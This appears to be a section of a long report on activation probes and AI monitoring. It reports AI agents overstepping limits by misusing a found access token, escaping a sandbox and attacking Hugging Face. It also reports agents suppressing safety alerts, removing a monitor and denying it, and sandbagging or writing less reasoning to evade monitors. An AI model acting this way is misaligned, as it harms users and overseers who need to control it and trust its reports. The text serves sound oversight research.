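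Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a middle layer of the sidecar, then trained probes on its features to label each token as one kind of personal data or none. For privacy reasons, all the labelled training messages were artificial, but the final test used real messages in English and Japanese. The SAE probes generalised from artificial to real messages much better than probes on raw activations. Tillman and Mossing had found the opposite when they moved from English to other languages. Goodfire suggests several reasons for its unusual result, including that its autoencoder was smaller and that its probes labelled single tokens instead of whole texts. In a separate comparison on artificial data, the SAE probes did better on Japanese and mixed text but not on English alone.

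Goodfire scored the methods by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The SAE probe reached 96% at finding the personal data, compared with 51% when the researchers asked the same Llama model to find it. The model's activations therefore contained much more usable information than its answers. Commercial language models that performed about as well as the probe cost 10 to 500 times as much.

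However, Goodfire also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a text model considerably smaller than the sidecar, for the same task. It matched the SAE probe's recall when a detector had to mark an item of personal data exactly, and beat it when marking half the item was enough. Goodfire argues for probes on the grounds that Rakuten can add new ones to the same sidecar with almost no extra computation and without disturbing the old ones. That argument makes sense for a company with dozens of rules to enforce, but one that only needs to find personal data would probably do better with the fine-tuned model.

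### The deployments compared

| Deployment | What the detector reads | What a flag triggers | What has been measured | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, cyber probes on Gemini | Activations from one layer as the model reads the prompt, in the published experiments | Not specified; in the experiments, a language model checks uncertain cases | Missed attacks and false alarms for experimental probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Error rates in service, the versions of Gemini covered and the response to a flag |
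| Anthropic, Constitutional Classifiers++ | Activations from all layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during the exchange | A text classifier reads the exchange, and the combined score decides whether to refuse | 5.5% of live traffic passed on, 0.05% flagged for refusal; one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts | Recall on live traffic, and whether flags in the December trial changed any replies |
| Anthropic, cyber probes from Claude Opus 4.6 | Activations while Claude writes | Possible misuse goes to enforcement, which "may include" blocking | No error rates in the press reports | How often flags lead to blocking |
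| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, GPT-6 Astra | Activations while the model writes, and activations that indicate the topic | A pause and a separate check, or a reading by the safety reasoner | For GPT-5.6, recall of the whole system: 94.8% in biology, 80.6% in cybersecurity | Recall and false positive rate of the activation classifiers alone |
| Rakuten, personal data | SAE features of a separate Llama 3.1 8B | Removal of the personal data before further processing | F1 of 96%; recall on real messages before deployment | Results since deployment |

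## Watching a deployed model for its own misbehaviour

A misuse screen looks for harmful requests and harmful replies, but a model can do damage when there are neither. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulated task in which an employee wanted to know why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra looked through the service's settings, found its secret access token and used the token to read Slack messages as if it were the service. The request was harmless and reading settings is common in debugging, but nobody had given the model permission to use the token. To recognise this kind of misbehaviour, a monitor has to compare what the model did with what the user had authorised.

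OpenAI treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to harm. Models could also take unauthorised actions inside the company, where they write code and run experiments long before any customer uses them.

Natural examples of serious misbehaviour are rare, even at OpenAI. The Slack case comes from an exercise in which OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks, while a monitor graded the results from 0 to 4. Grade 3 is for behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. The monitor flagged Astra 34 times at grade 3 or above, about once per 1,600 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. Grade 4 is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan, and OpenAI has seen it only in false alarms and in tests designed to trigger it.

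Intent matters as well, because the same action can have different causes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) describes two cases from ordinary engineering work at OpenAI. In one, a researcher had told an agent not to post anything in Slack. The agent first treated automatic safety alerts as exempt, then reversed this and had them suppressed. In the other, an agent removed a monitor while copying a set-up from existing code, and denied it when the user asked. Carelessness, overly literal obedience and a tendency to avoid oversight could each explain such behaviour, and each would need a different remedy. OpenAI says it doesn't yet have a satisfying explanation. It plans to test the agents on paired scenarios, rerun them from the same point and probe their activations.

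### OpenAI's monitor for GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, it extended its internal misalignment monitoring to customers' use of the model. The monitor reads the model's inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and outputs. It covers all of Astra's tool-using traffic inside and outside the company except traffic through the Chat Completions programming interface, which OpenAI leaves out because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time there.

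The monitor works alongside the agent and doesn't approve each action in advance. If it detects a potentially severe problem, it can pause or end the conversation. In some products the user can then review what the agent did and decide whether to let it continue. OpenAI acknowledges that the monitor can miss misbehaviour and that harmful actions can occur before it intervenes. OpenAI also warns that the checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI's description of the monitor doesn't include recall or a false positive rate for customers' traffic, so customers can't tell how often either error happens.

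This monitor reads text. Astra also has activation classifiers, but OpenAI describes them as part of the separate system for misuse. In the card, OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives to chain-of-thought monitoring, including activation monitoring and training methods that encourage models to stay easy to monitor.

### Less evidence in the written reasoning

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. To measure it, OpenAI gave one monitor only the reasoning, another only the actions and outputs, and another the full record.

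Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, both from its reasoning alone and from the full record, mainly because it wrote shorter reasoning and sometimes none. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length, the difference mostly disappeared in several tests but remained in others.

Astra was easier to judge than Sol from its actions alone, but this was not always reassuring. In one test, both models smuggled confidential figures out in a document, and Astra scored better because it hid them less skilfully.

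Astra can also do more than Sol without writing anything down. UK AISI estimated that, with no written reasoning, Astra solves half of competition maths problems that take humans 30.9 minutes, while Sol solves half of those that take 3.6 minutes. UK AISI cautions that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. But if even half of the increase is real, Astra can do much more work that a monitor of its written reasoning would miss.

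The model has more control over the reasoning it does write. OpenAI tested this by telling models to follow rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lower-case letters. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. OpenAI treats this measure as an early warning, because writing in lower case is different from hiding a plan. But a model that can't control its reasoning at all would have difficulty concealing anything in it.

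Tests of concealment gave mixed results. OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target that it would normally have left alone. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI merely mentioned that such a monitor was present, Astra wrote much less, and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks. A monitor with the full record still caught them all. Astra also failed to hide maths problems that it could solve only by reasoning in writing. OpenAI concludes that evasion may mostly be a risk in tasks that don't need written reasoning.

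The results were worst for *sandbagging*, deliberately doing badly on a test. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge without being detected, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of cases, compared with nearly all of Sol's. On programming tasks, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught 2.1% of cases, even with the full record. Sandbagging can be harder to detect than an attack, which leaves a trail of commands, because a deliberately wrong answer can look exactly like an honest mistake. OpenAI writes that if Astra sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

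These findings also complicate OpenAI's claim that Astra misbehaves less. OpenAI identified misalignment in the simulated coding tasks by judging the model's chain of thought, and Astra's contains less incriminating information. Part of the fall from 73 severe flags to 34 could therefore be due to the monitor missing more misbehaviour. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, since many severe actions, such as using a stolen token, are visible in the tool calls.

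*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) gives a broader account of the decline. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, calls chain-of-thought monitoring the company's primary bet for checking how a model's alignment carries over to new situations. The idea is to reward the results of reasoning but not the reasoning itself, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide anything in it. However, agents now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages, so supervised and unsupervised text are becoming harder to separate. Pachocki adds that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without it.

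The problem also appears outside one company's tests. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in its pre-release testing, several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

In an ordinary language model, each token passes through every layer once. With *recurrent depth*, also called looping, part of the network processes the same token several times before the model continues. For example, a 40-layer model that runs ten of its layers three times puts each token through 60 steps of processing with only 40 layers of weights. As an earlier section explained, an ordinary model can return information to its lower layers only by writing a token. A looped model can also return information between passes, without writing any text.

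Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, describes reactions to a report in The Information, a technology publication, that Astra uses this looping technique. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, called the choice "potentially reckless". Several other experts worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Looping can save a lot of computing power, so other companies may copy it and add more passes until most of the reasoning is hidden.

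Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the reasoning legible. He expected chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". In a public post, he wrote that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, their hidden processing per token is not far outside the range of ordinary models, since running 30 layers twice takes as many steps as running 60 layers once.

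In the card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture don't explain the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning. It found that this control grew during reinforcement learning, unlike in earlier models. A model's architecture normally stays the same during that training, so it can't account for the growth by itself. But OpenAI also found that control over reasoning correlates with the ability to work without it, and extra passes could plausibly improve that ability, so looping might contribute indirectly. The card doesn't include a direct test, which would compare otherwise similar models trained with and without looping, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's judgment of how small the effect is.

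The company that runs a looped model can still read its activations. A probe could read them after each pass, although its builders would have to check whether a direction keeps its meaning from one pass to the next. If companies adopt more looping, monitoring activations becomes more important, because the written reasoning covers a smaller share of the model's work.

### What companies do with their own agents

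In September, Transformer quoted Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that monitorability was a core part of the company's strategy against misalignment and had "no good substitute now". Pachocki wrote that OpenAI was still pursuing a combination of chain-of-thought and activation monitoring.

By the end of October, OpenAI's internal system included activation probes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as "Layer 0", before a reviewing model, an investigating agent and a further automated investigation. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), the reviewer reads the conversation and the chain of thought, the agent reconstructs what happened, and for sensitive work the system also checks network records. This matches OpenAI's account of monitoring training runs, described at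 the start. These layers belong to the internal system, so they are not evidence that the monitor on customers' traffic also reads activations.

OpenAI tested the expanded system on a recording of its most serious incident. In July 2026, a group of its agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that, in the test, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. In a separate incident in September, a model reached the live internet during training. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

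The September result is better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI had expanded the system in response to the incident used in the replay. Neither result shows what the probes contributed, since an escape onto the internet leaves clear traces in tool calls and the text reviewer might have caught both incidents without any probe.

Detection also helps only if someone responds. Diario TI reports that outside frontier training, OpenAI's alerts reach the people responsible only during working hours, and that the alerts are switched off for internal coding traffic. OpenAI has also found several cases in which a monitored agent started a new deployment without monitoring. Probes would miss such deployments just as text monitors do, unless OpenAI attached them to every copy of the model it runs.

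Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind appears to have said publicly that it uses activations to monitor its own agents at work. Anthropic reviews its internal agents' transcripts after the fact, using models weaker than the ones they check. For some traffic it reviews only a 0.2% sample, and the incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations occurred in that traffic. Its feature monitoring for Mythos Preview, described earlier, did use activations, but on transcripts from training. Its cyber probes on Claude are used to look for misuse by customers, and Google DeepMind's published account of probes in Gemini also concerns misuse. Diario TI says the systems of all three companies depend on reading the models' reasoning.

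Suppliers of interpretability tools are more confident. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies cheating for a higher score, and probes that detect it in real time. Reward hacking is a sensible target because a developer can often verify that a model cheated without proving what it believed. But Goodfire has a commercial interest in this result, and the signal may also appear when a model works honestly on a badly designed test. A company would need to test the probes on its own agents before relying on them.

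### Activation monitors tested on agents

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), Xueping Gao of Alibaba Cloud compared monitors that read activations with monitors that use only visible information, and asked whether either could support a practical alarm. Gao fixed the thresholds before looking at the test data, as a company has to do when it deploys a monitor. The table shows results for the monitors that use activations, alone or together with visible information.

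| Test | AUROC | Detection with a threshold set for 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising high-stakes messages | 0.957 | 64.2% |
| Predicting whether a model will refuse | 0.935 | 71.9% |
| Predicting whether an agent will obey instructions planted in a tool's output | 0.922 | 0 of 38 cases |
| Agents working in business software | 0.874 | Too few harmless examples to set a threshold |

In the first two tests, activations substantially improved detection at low false alarm rates, but neither test involved an agent doing something harmful. For the two agent tests, Gao concludes only that the activations contain usable information, not that they add to what the text already provides.

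A monitor can catch 0 of 38 cases despite an AUROC of 0.922 because a strict threshold depends almost entirely on the highest-scoring harmless attempts. If these score higher than every bad attempt, the monitor catches nothing, as happened with one of the lie probes described earlier.

Gao's test was also demanding because the agent tried each task ten times, and the false alarm limit applied to all ten attempts together. If errors are independent, a 5% chance of a false alarm per attempt becomes a 40.1% chance of at least one over ten attempts and 64.2% over twenty. A threshold that controls false alarms over ten attempts must therefore be much stricter than one for a single attempt. The thresholds also transferred poorly. In the same test, Gao set two other monitors to allow false alarms in 10% of cases, but they produced them in 18.7% and 20.0%.

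The experiment used a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and had two fewer bad cases than Gao had set as the minimum for a reliable result. It also concerned attackers' instructions hidden in a tool's output, rather than a model overstepping its task unprompted. It can't show how OpenAI's probes perform on Astra, but it does give a good reason not to infer from a high AUROC that a probe is ready to stop an agent.

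### Before a probe may stop work

A company that already runs a text monitor needs to know what a probe would add. Suppose it stages 100 incidents, of which the text monitor catches 80 and the probe catches 60. The probe adds nothing if all 60 are among the 80, but if it catches 12 of the 20 that the text monitor missed, the two together catch 92. The share of the text monitor's misses that the probe catches is therefore more informative than the share of all incidents it catches. Anthropic found that its probe and text classifier made different mistakes on jailbreaks, but the comparison would have to be repeated for agents' misbehaviour.

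The comparison also needs a strong text monitor, because a probe's gain over a weak one may disappear when the company uses a better one. Gao points out that activations are a fixed function of the model's weights and what it has read, so an ideal observer with all of that information could work out everything the activations contain. A probe can still be useful because it makes some information much easier to extract, and with less compute.

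Staged tests can overstate how well probes work, for a reason that doesn't apply to text monitors. When OpenAI instructs Astra to carry out sabotage, it removes the instruction from the record before giving the record to the text monitor, but it can't remove the instruction's effect on Astra's activations in the same way. A probe could score well by detecting that somebody had ordered the sabotage, and then miss a model that acted without orders. The same problem made some deception probes look better than they were, and it is especially serious for sandbagging, where a probe would be most useful. A better test would use models that learned the behaviour in training, with no instruction in the prompt.

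False alarms limit monitoring more for agents than for chat. Suppose a probe checks an agent at each of 100 steps and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless steps. If the errors are independent, the probe would interrupt about 9.5% of harmless tasks. Over the 54,218 tasks in OpenAI's simulation, that is more than 5,000 interruptions, compared with 34 severe flags for Astra. To interrupt only 34 harmless tasks, the probe would need a false positive rate of about 0.0006% per step. Errors within one task are probably correlated, which would reduce the number of interrupted tasks, but a company has to measure the reduction on whole tasks rather than assume it.

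It takes a lot of data to establish such a low rate. Gao gives the minimum number of independent harmless tasks as

m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α),

where α is the highest acceptable false alarm rate and δ is the accepted chance that the true rate is higher. With both at 5%, a company needs 59 tasks. With α at 10%, it needs 29, and Gao's test in business software had only 23. If a company wants to interrupt no more than 0.063% of harmless tasks, the share of tasks on which Astra received severe flags, it needs almost 4,800. That is easy for OpenAI but not for a small business with its own agents. Even then, the calculation only allows the company to set a threshold, and the probe may catch very little at that setting.

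A probe can be useful long before it meets this standard if its alarms have milder consequences. It can send a case to a text reviewer, as in OpenAI's layered system, or delay a risky command until a person approves it. If the reviewer also reads cases that the probe did not flag, the probe can only add detections. But if the reviewer reads only flagged cases, as in two-stage screening, it never sees the incidents that the probe misses, even those that would have been obvious in the text.

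Like OpenAI's misuse classifiers, a misalignment probe would probably need new training and tuning for each model. The company can quickly measure the retrained probe's false alarm rate because ordinary work is plentiful. Measuring recall is much harder, because the new model may not yet have done anything seriously wrong. The company can run transcripts of the old model's misbehaviour through the new model and read its activations, but the new model didn't choose those actions, so its activations may differ from those it would have if it were misbehaving itself. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of internal work and to shut down work that falls short. If a safety case relies on a probe, it should include new staged tests for each model, and until those are done, the company should use the text monitor to determine when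 to stop the agent.

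## Checking a company's claim from outside

OpenAI can test its own probes on staged incidents and measure how much they help. But a customer, journalist or regulator usually starts with one sentence in an announcement or news story, and has to work out what it commits the company to.

### A procedure for reading a claim

The card for GPT-5.6 is a good one to practise on, because it is more specific than most.

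1. Find the company's own words. News reports can make a claim stronger, as VentureBeat did when it turned Anthropic's remarks about persona vectors into a plan for Claude. It is also worth saving a dated copy, since companies edit these documents. OpenAI added a passage to the GPT-5.6 card more than three weeks after publishing it.
2. Look at the verb and its tense. "Can be used" and "informed" commit a company to little, as the first section explained. OpenAI writes that Sol and Terra "are served with newly added activation classifiers", which is a claim about the product as it runs. "Is deploying" describes a launch, so check whether later documents still mention the probe.
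3. Identify the models, products and customers that the claim covers. The GPT-5.6 claim leaves out Luna, for example, so a user who retries a blocked prompt on a less capable model may no longer be covered by it.
4. Look for error rates and check what they measure. The card's recall of 80.6% in cybersecurity is for the whole screen on deliberately hard examples.
5. Look for a comparison with the safeguard switched off. Suppose a system stops 950 of 1,000 harmful requests, and its probe flags 800 of them. The company could truthfully report that the probe detects 80% of harmful requests. But if the system still stops 930 without the probe, the probe's real contribution is 20 requests. OpenAI published a comparison of this type for one jailbreak, but it switched off all blocking at once.
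6. Ask who else had access, and to what. An outsider who saw only the model's replies can't confirm how the company produced them.

### Why a blocked answer doesn't identify its cause

Users who send harmful requests to GPT-5.6 Sol can see which ones fail, but not whether the model's own training or one of the screens described earlier stopped them. OpenAI may also have put an account under stricter settings because of earlier requests, so two users can get different results from the same prompt.

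When a safeguard stops a request, the user sees a refusal, a reply that breaks off or an error message. A refusal in the model's usual style suggests that the model was trained to refuse, but a company can attach any message to a block. A delay might come from an activation classifier or from a busy server. Even when an activation classifier flags a request, a second check determines whether it is blocked, so if both steps were necessary, neither alone caused the block.

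Training alone also accounts for many refusals. In OpenAI's test of severe biology prompts without monitoring, 94.3% of Sol's replies were safe. If a tester sent 1,000 similar prompts, the classifiers would have only about 57 unsafe replies to stop, so the tester could learn little about the classifiers from the total number of safe replies.

Comparing Sol with Luna, which has no activation classifiers, doesn't isolate the classifiers' effect, because the two models also differ in training and ability. On the same biology test, Luna's replies were safe 94.6% of the time.

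An answer that isn't blocked is no more informative, because the probe may have missed it or flagged it without stopping it. If a flag only adds a note to the account, the user sees no sign of it.

### The published claims by grade

The table below applies the four grades of evidence from the first section to companies' claims about models they train or serve.

| Claim | Grade | What would raise it |
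|---|---|---|
| Google uses misuse probes in user-facing Gemini | Bare statement | Versions covered and error rates in service |
| Google's experimental probes detect cyber misuse on Gemini 2.5 Flash | Method and numbers | A repeat by outsiders |
| Anthropic ran its probe-based screen on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | Method and numbers | Recall on live traffic, and whether flags stopped replies |
| Anthropic's cyber probes monitor Claude from Opus 4.6 onwards | Bare statement | Error rates and the share of flags that lead to blocking |
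| OpenAI runs activation classifiers on GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra and GPT-6 Astra | Bare statement for the classifiers; outsiders have tested the whole screen | A test with only these classifiers switched off |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents includes activation probes | Bare statement for the probes | A count of incidents that only the probes caught |
| Anthropic monitored features during Mythos Preview's training | Method, but no error rates | The share of false flags and missed problems |
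| Anthropic did not use feature activations as a direct training signal for Mythos Preview | Bare statement | An outside check of the training code and reward records |
| Anthropic measures unspoken test awareness in Claude before release | Method and numbers | The same analysis by an outsider |
| Anthropic's decoder and J-space research describes Claude's internal states | Method and numbers; outsiders can try the methods on open models | An outside test on Claude |
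| Anthropic served a steered Claude 3 Sonnet for a day | Method, with a public demonstration | Inspection of the steering while it ran |
| OpenAI found features in GPT-4o that drive emergent misalignment | Method and numbers; others found a similar pattern in open models | An outside test on GPT-4o |
| Rakuten uses probes to remove personal data | Method and numbers, from the supplier | Error rates since deployment |

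A company's claim about a probe, given without evidence, may well be true, but it gives customers no basis for estimating how often the probe fails, which they need to know to decide how much to rely on it.

### Companies without a row

The table has no rows for Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba. These companies may still monitor activations. A probe leaves no visible trace in a reply, and a company may prefer not to tell attackers about it.

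Even if a careful search finds no statement from a company that it uses probes, that is only moderate evidence that it doesn't. Suppose half of all AI companies used probes and 60% of those said so. Out of 100 companies, 20 would use probes without saying so and 50 would not use them, so a company that had said nothing would still have a 20 in 70, or about 29%, chance of using them.

*AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* recommends a stricter rule, which is to assume that a company can't see all the ways its staff use its models, and the risks involved, unless the company specifically says otherwise. This is a sensible way to decide what to rely on, because a customer can't count on a safeguard that the company never promised. However, the assumption isn't evidence about which companies have probes.

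Research by a company's employees doesn't show what the company does for its customers either. For example, Gao of Alibaba Cloud compared activation monitors on a small, open Qwen model, not on Alibaba's customer service. Microsoft and Amazon also sell access to models from other developers, so their customers should ask which company runs the safeguards and whether those safeguards are the same as in the developer's own product.

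### What outside testers have received

Outside testers usually get more access than customers do, but most of what they get is text. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (late 2025) listed the access that OpenAI had given to outside testers. No tester had continuous access for more than three weeks. The deepest access was to a model with its safety filters off and to versions not trained to refuse harmful requests. With these versions, a tester can separate the effect of training from the combined effect of the filters, but measuring a probe's contribution requires a way to turn the probe on and off separately.

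For GPT-5.6, OpenAI's private testers, such as UK AISI, could see the safety reasoner's chain of thought and the labels from the classifiers. OpenAI's description of this access doesn't mention activations. If the labels show which kind of classifier raised each flag, testers could still count the cases that only the activation classifiers caught.

Uneven access can also make a comparison unreliable. When UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol for sabotage, it could read the model's full chain of thought, but it didn't have the same access to the older models it used for comparison. A difference in results might therefore come from the models themselves or from how much of their reasoning the testers could see.

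METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has had access to models before their release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. Meta is rarely named alongside the other three, but this access was to what the models write, so it is not evidence that Meta monitors activations.

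### The case for white-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs may miss problems they could find with access to weights, activations and gradients. Casper and colleagues also ask for what they call outside-the-box access, which covers code, documentation, data and deployment details.

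Evaluation awareness has since made the argument more urgent. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes a joint project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the written reasoning of the model o3. Removing remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such remarks in another set of runs lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary customer can't edit a model's reasoning, so they couldn't find out how much of its good behaviour depended on the model suspecting a test.

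Editing the model's reasoning doesn't help when the model recognises a test without writing this down. Apollo Research therefore asks companies to give outside evaluators activations by default whenever there is reason to suspect evaluation awareness or sandbagging. It also asks for "steerable endpoints", interfaces that let an outsider turn down a model's internal representation of being in a test, as Anthropic did in its own examinations. The outsider might not need to receive the weights or the direction used for steering.

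Apollo Research argues that training can suppress a signal in activations less easily than one in a model's outputs. That may be true in general, but its own deception probe nearly failed on models trained to lie, which is a reason not to count on it. Its proposal for equal access is more convincing. Outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what a company's staff used to reach a conclusion, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it. This would be reasonable even if activation readings turned out to be unreliable, because outsiders would need the same readings to discover that. Apollo Research does such evaluations itself and would benefit from better access.

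An auditor could not confirm from activations alone that a company screens its customers' traffic with a probe, because activations don't show what runs on the company's servers. With outside-the-box access to the company's logs, the auditor could send test requests through an ordinary customer account, find the probe's scores for them in the logs, and recompute the scores from the activations. If the scores matched, the auditor would know that the probe runs in the product. The auditor could then repeat the requests with the probe switched off to measure how many additional ones it stops.

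### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with nearly the same access as its staff. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing the final version of a model isn't enough. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were at a much earlier stage of development, and some risks depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every copy of a model it runs.

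Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* (2026), six METR employees have offices, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing the content. Other evaluators start with less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, which includes SecureBio, study a narrow question and need approval to publish.

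Anthropic's risk assessments draw on interpretability work, so METR may well see readings from Claude's activations. It is less clear whether METR can take its own readings. Anthropic withholds details of its models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says this is because evaluators may also work for other companies. Raw activations would reveal some of these details, such as the number of layers and the length of each list of numbers. Anthropic says it generally tries to share architecture information when the need is strong enough, after internal approval.

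OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). The four organisations it chose include Apollo Research, which is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether anyone would detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce, a research lab that studies the oversight of AI, is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests in a six-week pilot, which it describes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026).

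Goodfire's part of the programme comes closest to an outside examination of activations. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Goodfire's researchers will have access to internal signals from training and analyse the models' internal computations for known risks and unusual behaviour. If this goes as described, people outside OpenAI will read activations from its unreleased models.

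However, Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers improve their models, with some findings published along the way. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thinks this looks a lot like contract work. IT之家 relays a report in The Information that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Anthropic invested $1 million in it in 2025. A regulator who needs an independent verdict would want one from someone else, though these ties don't make Goodfire's findings wrong. The work also concerns training runs, so it may not test the activation classifiers on customers' traffic.

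Critics say the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. An assessor might learn from colleagues' messages there that a monitor was off for a month. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and the staff they may interview. Mother Jones isn't a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but Apollo Research's own account of its terms supports the point about interviews.

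OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees. The terms also give assessors some protection. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. It can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research establishes it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Those statements will be worth looking for first in the eventual reports, because they show which questions the assessors couldn't settle.

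### What laws and codes require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, comes closest to addressing activations. According to Apollo Research, the code calls for rigorous evaluations of the most capable models, including safeguards against deception by the model. Under the code, adequate access for a company's own evaluators includes activations and gradients where appropriate. Apollo Research wants further guidance on what outside evaluators should get, which suggests that the code doesn't clearly entitle them to the same access. The provisions it cites cover model evaluations and don't require a company to run a probe on its traffic or publish the probe's error rates.

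California's SB 53 and the corresponding New York law mainly require disclosure. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that developers must test their models, publish a summary of the results and a safety framework, and release system cards. Anthropic proposes a federal law that would also require regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator. The state laws produce more first-hand documents, which helps with the first step of the procedure above. But as Anthropic describes these laws, a company could comply without mentioning activations.

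Starting in 2028, Illinois will require audits. These will help check a claim about a probe only if they cover the probe and the auditor can see the serving system. The White House accord of September 2026 also commits companies to independent assessment, but the accord is voluntary.

Lawsuits may reveal more, because they can force a company to hand over records of what its monitors flagged and what staff did next, though the public may not see those records. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

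### Reasons for secrecy, and some answers

Companies have good reason to hide the details of a detector. An attacker who had a probe's weights and could compute the model's activations could try thousands of rewordings of a prompt on a private computer and keep those with low scores, without the company seeing the failed attempts.

A leaked probe is much less useful to an attacker if the model is closed, because the attacker can't get the model's activations. A leak would be more useful against Rakuten's screen, because anyone can compute the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. An attacker who also obtained Goodfire's autoencoder and probes could test attacks on the whole detector in advance.

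Companies also limit disclosure to protect trade secrets. Anthropic says some safety information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. NDTV, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. But commercially sensitive information may also be relevant to a model's risks.

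Privacy also limits access. To measure the probe's recall on live traffic, someone has to find the harmful conversations it missed, which means reading customers' messages. Even METR's team at Anthropic is not allowed to access customer data. An outside auditor may therefore have to rely on test requests or check how the company measures its own live error rates.

These reasons justify hiding a probe's weights and the cases it misses, but not its overall error rates. OpenAI has already published a figure of this type for its safeguards. It shared four scenarios for novel biological threats only with selected third parties, but reported an early recall of 93.5% on key prompts from testers working on related tasks. A company could report the same kind of figure for a probe alone.

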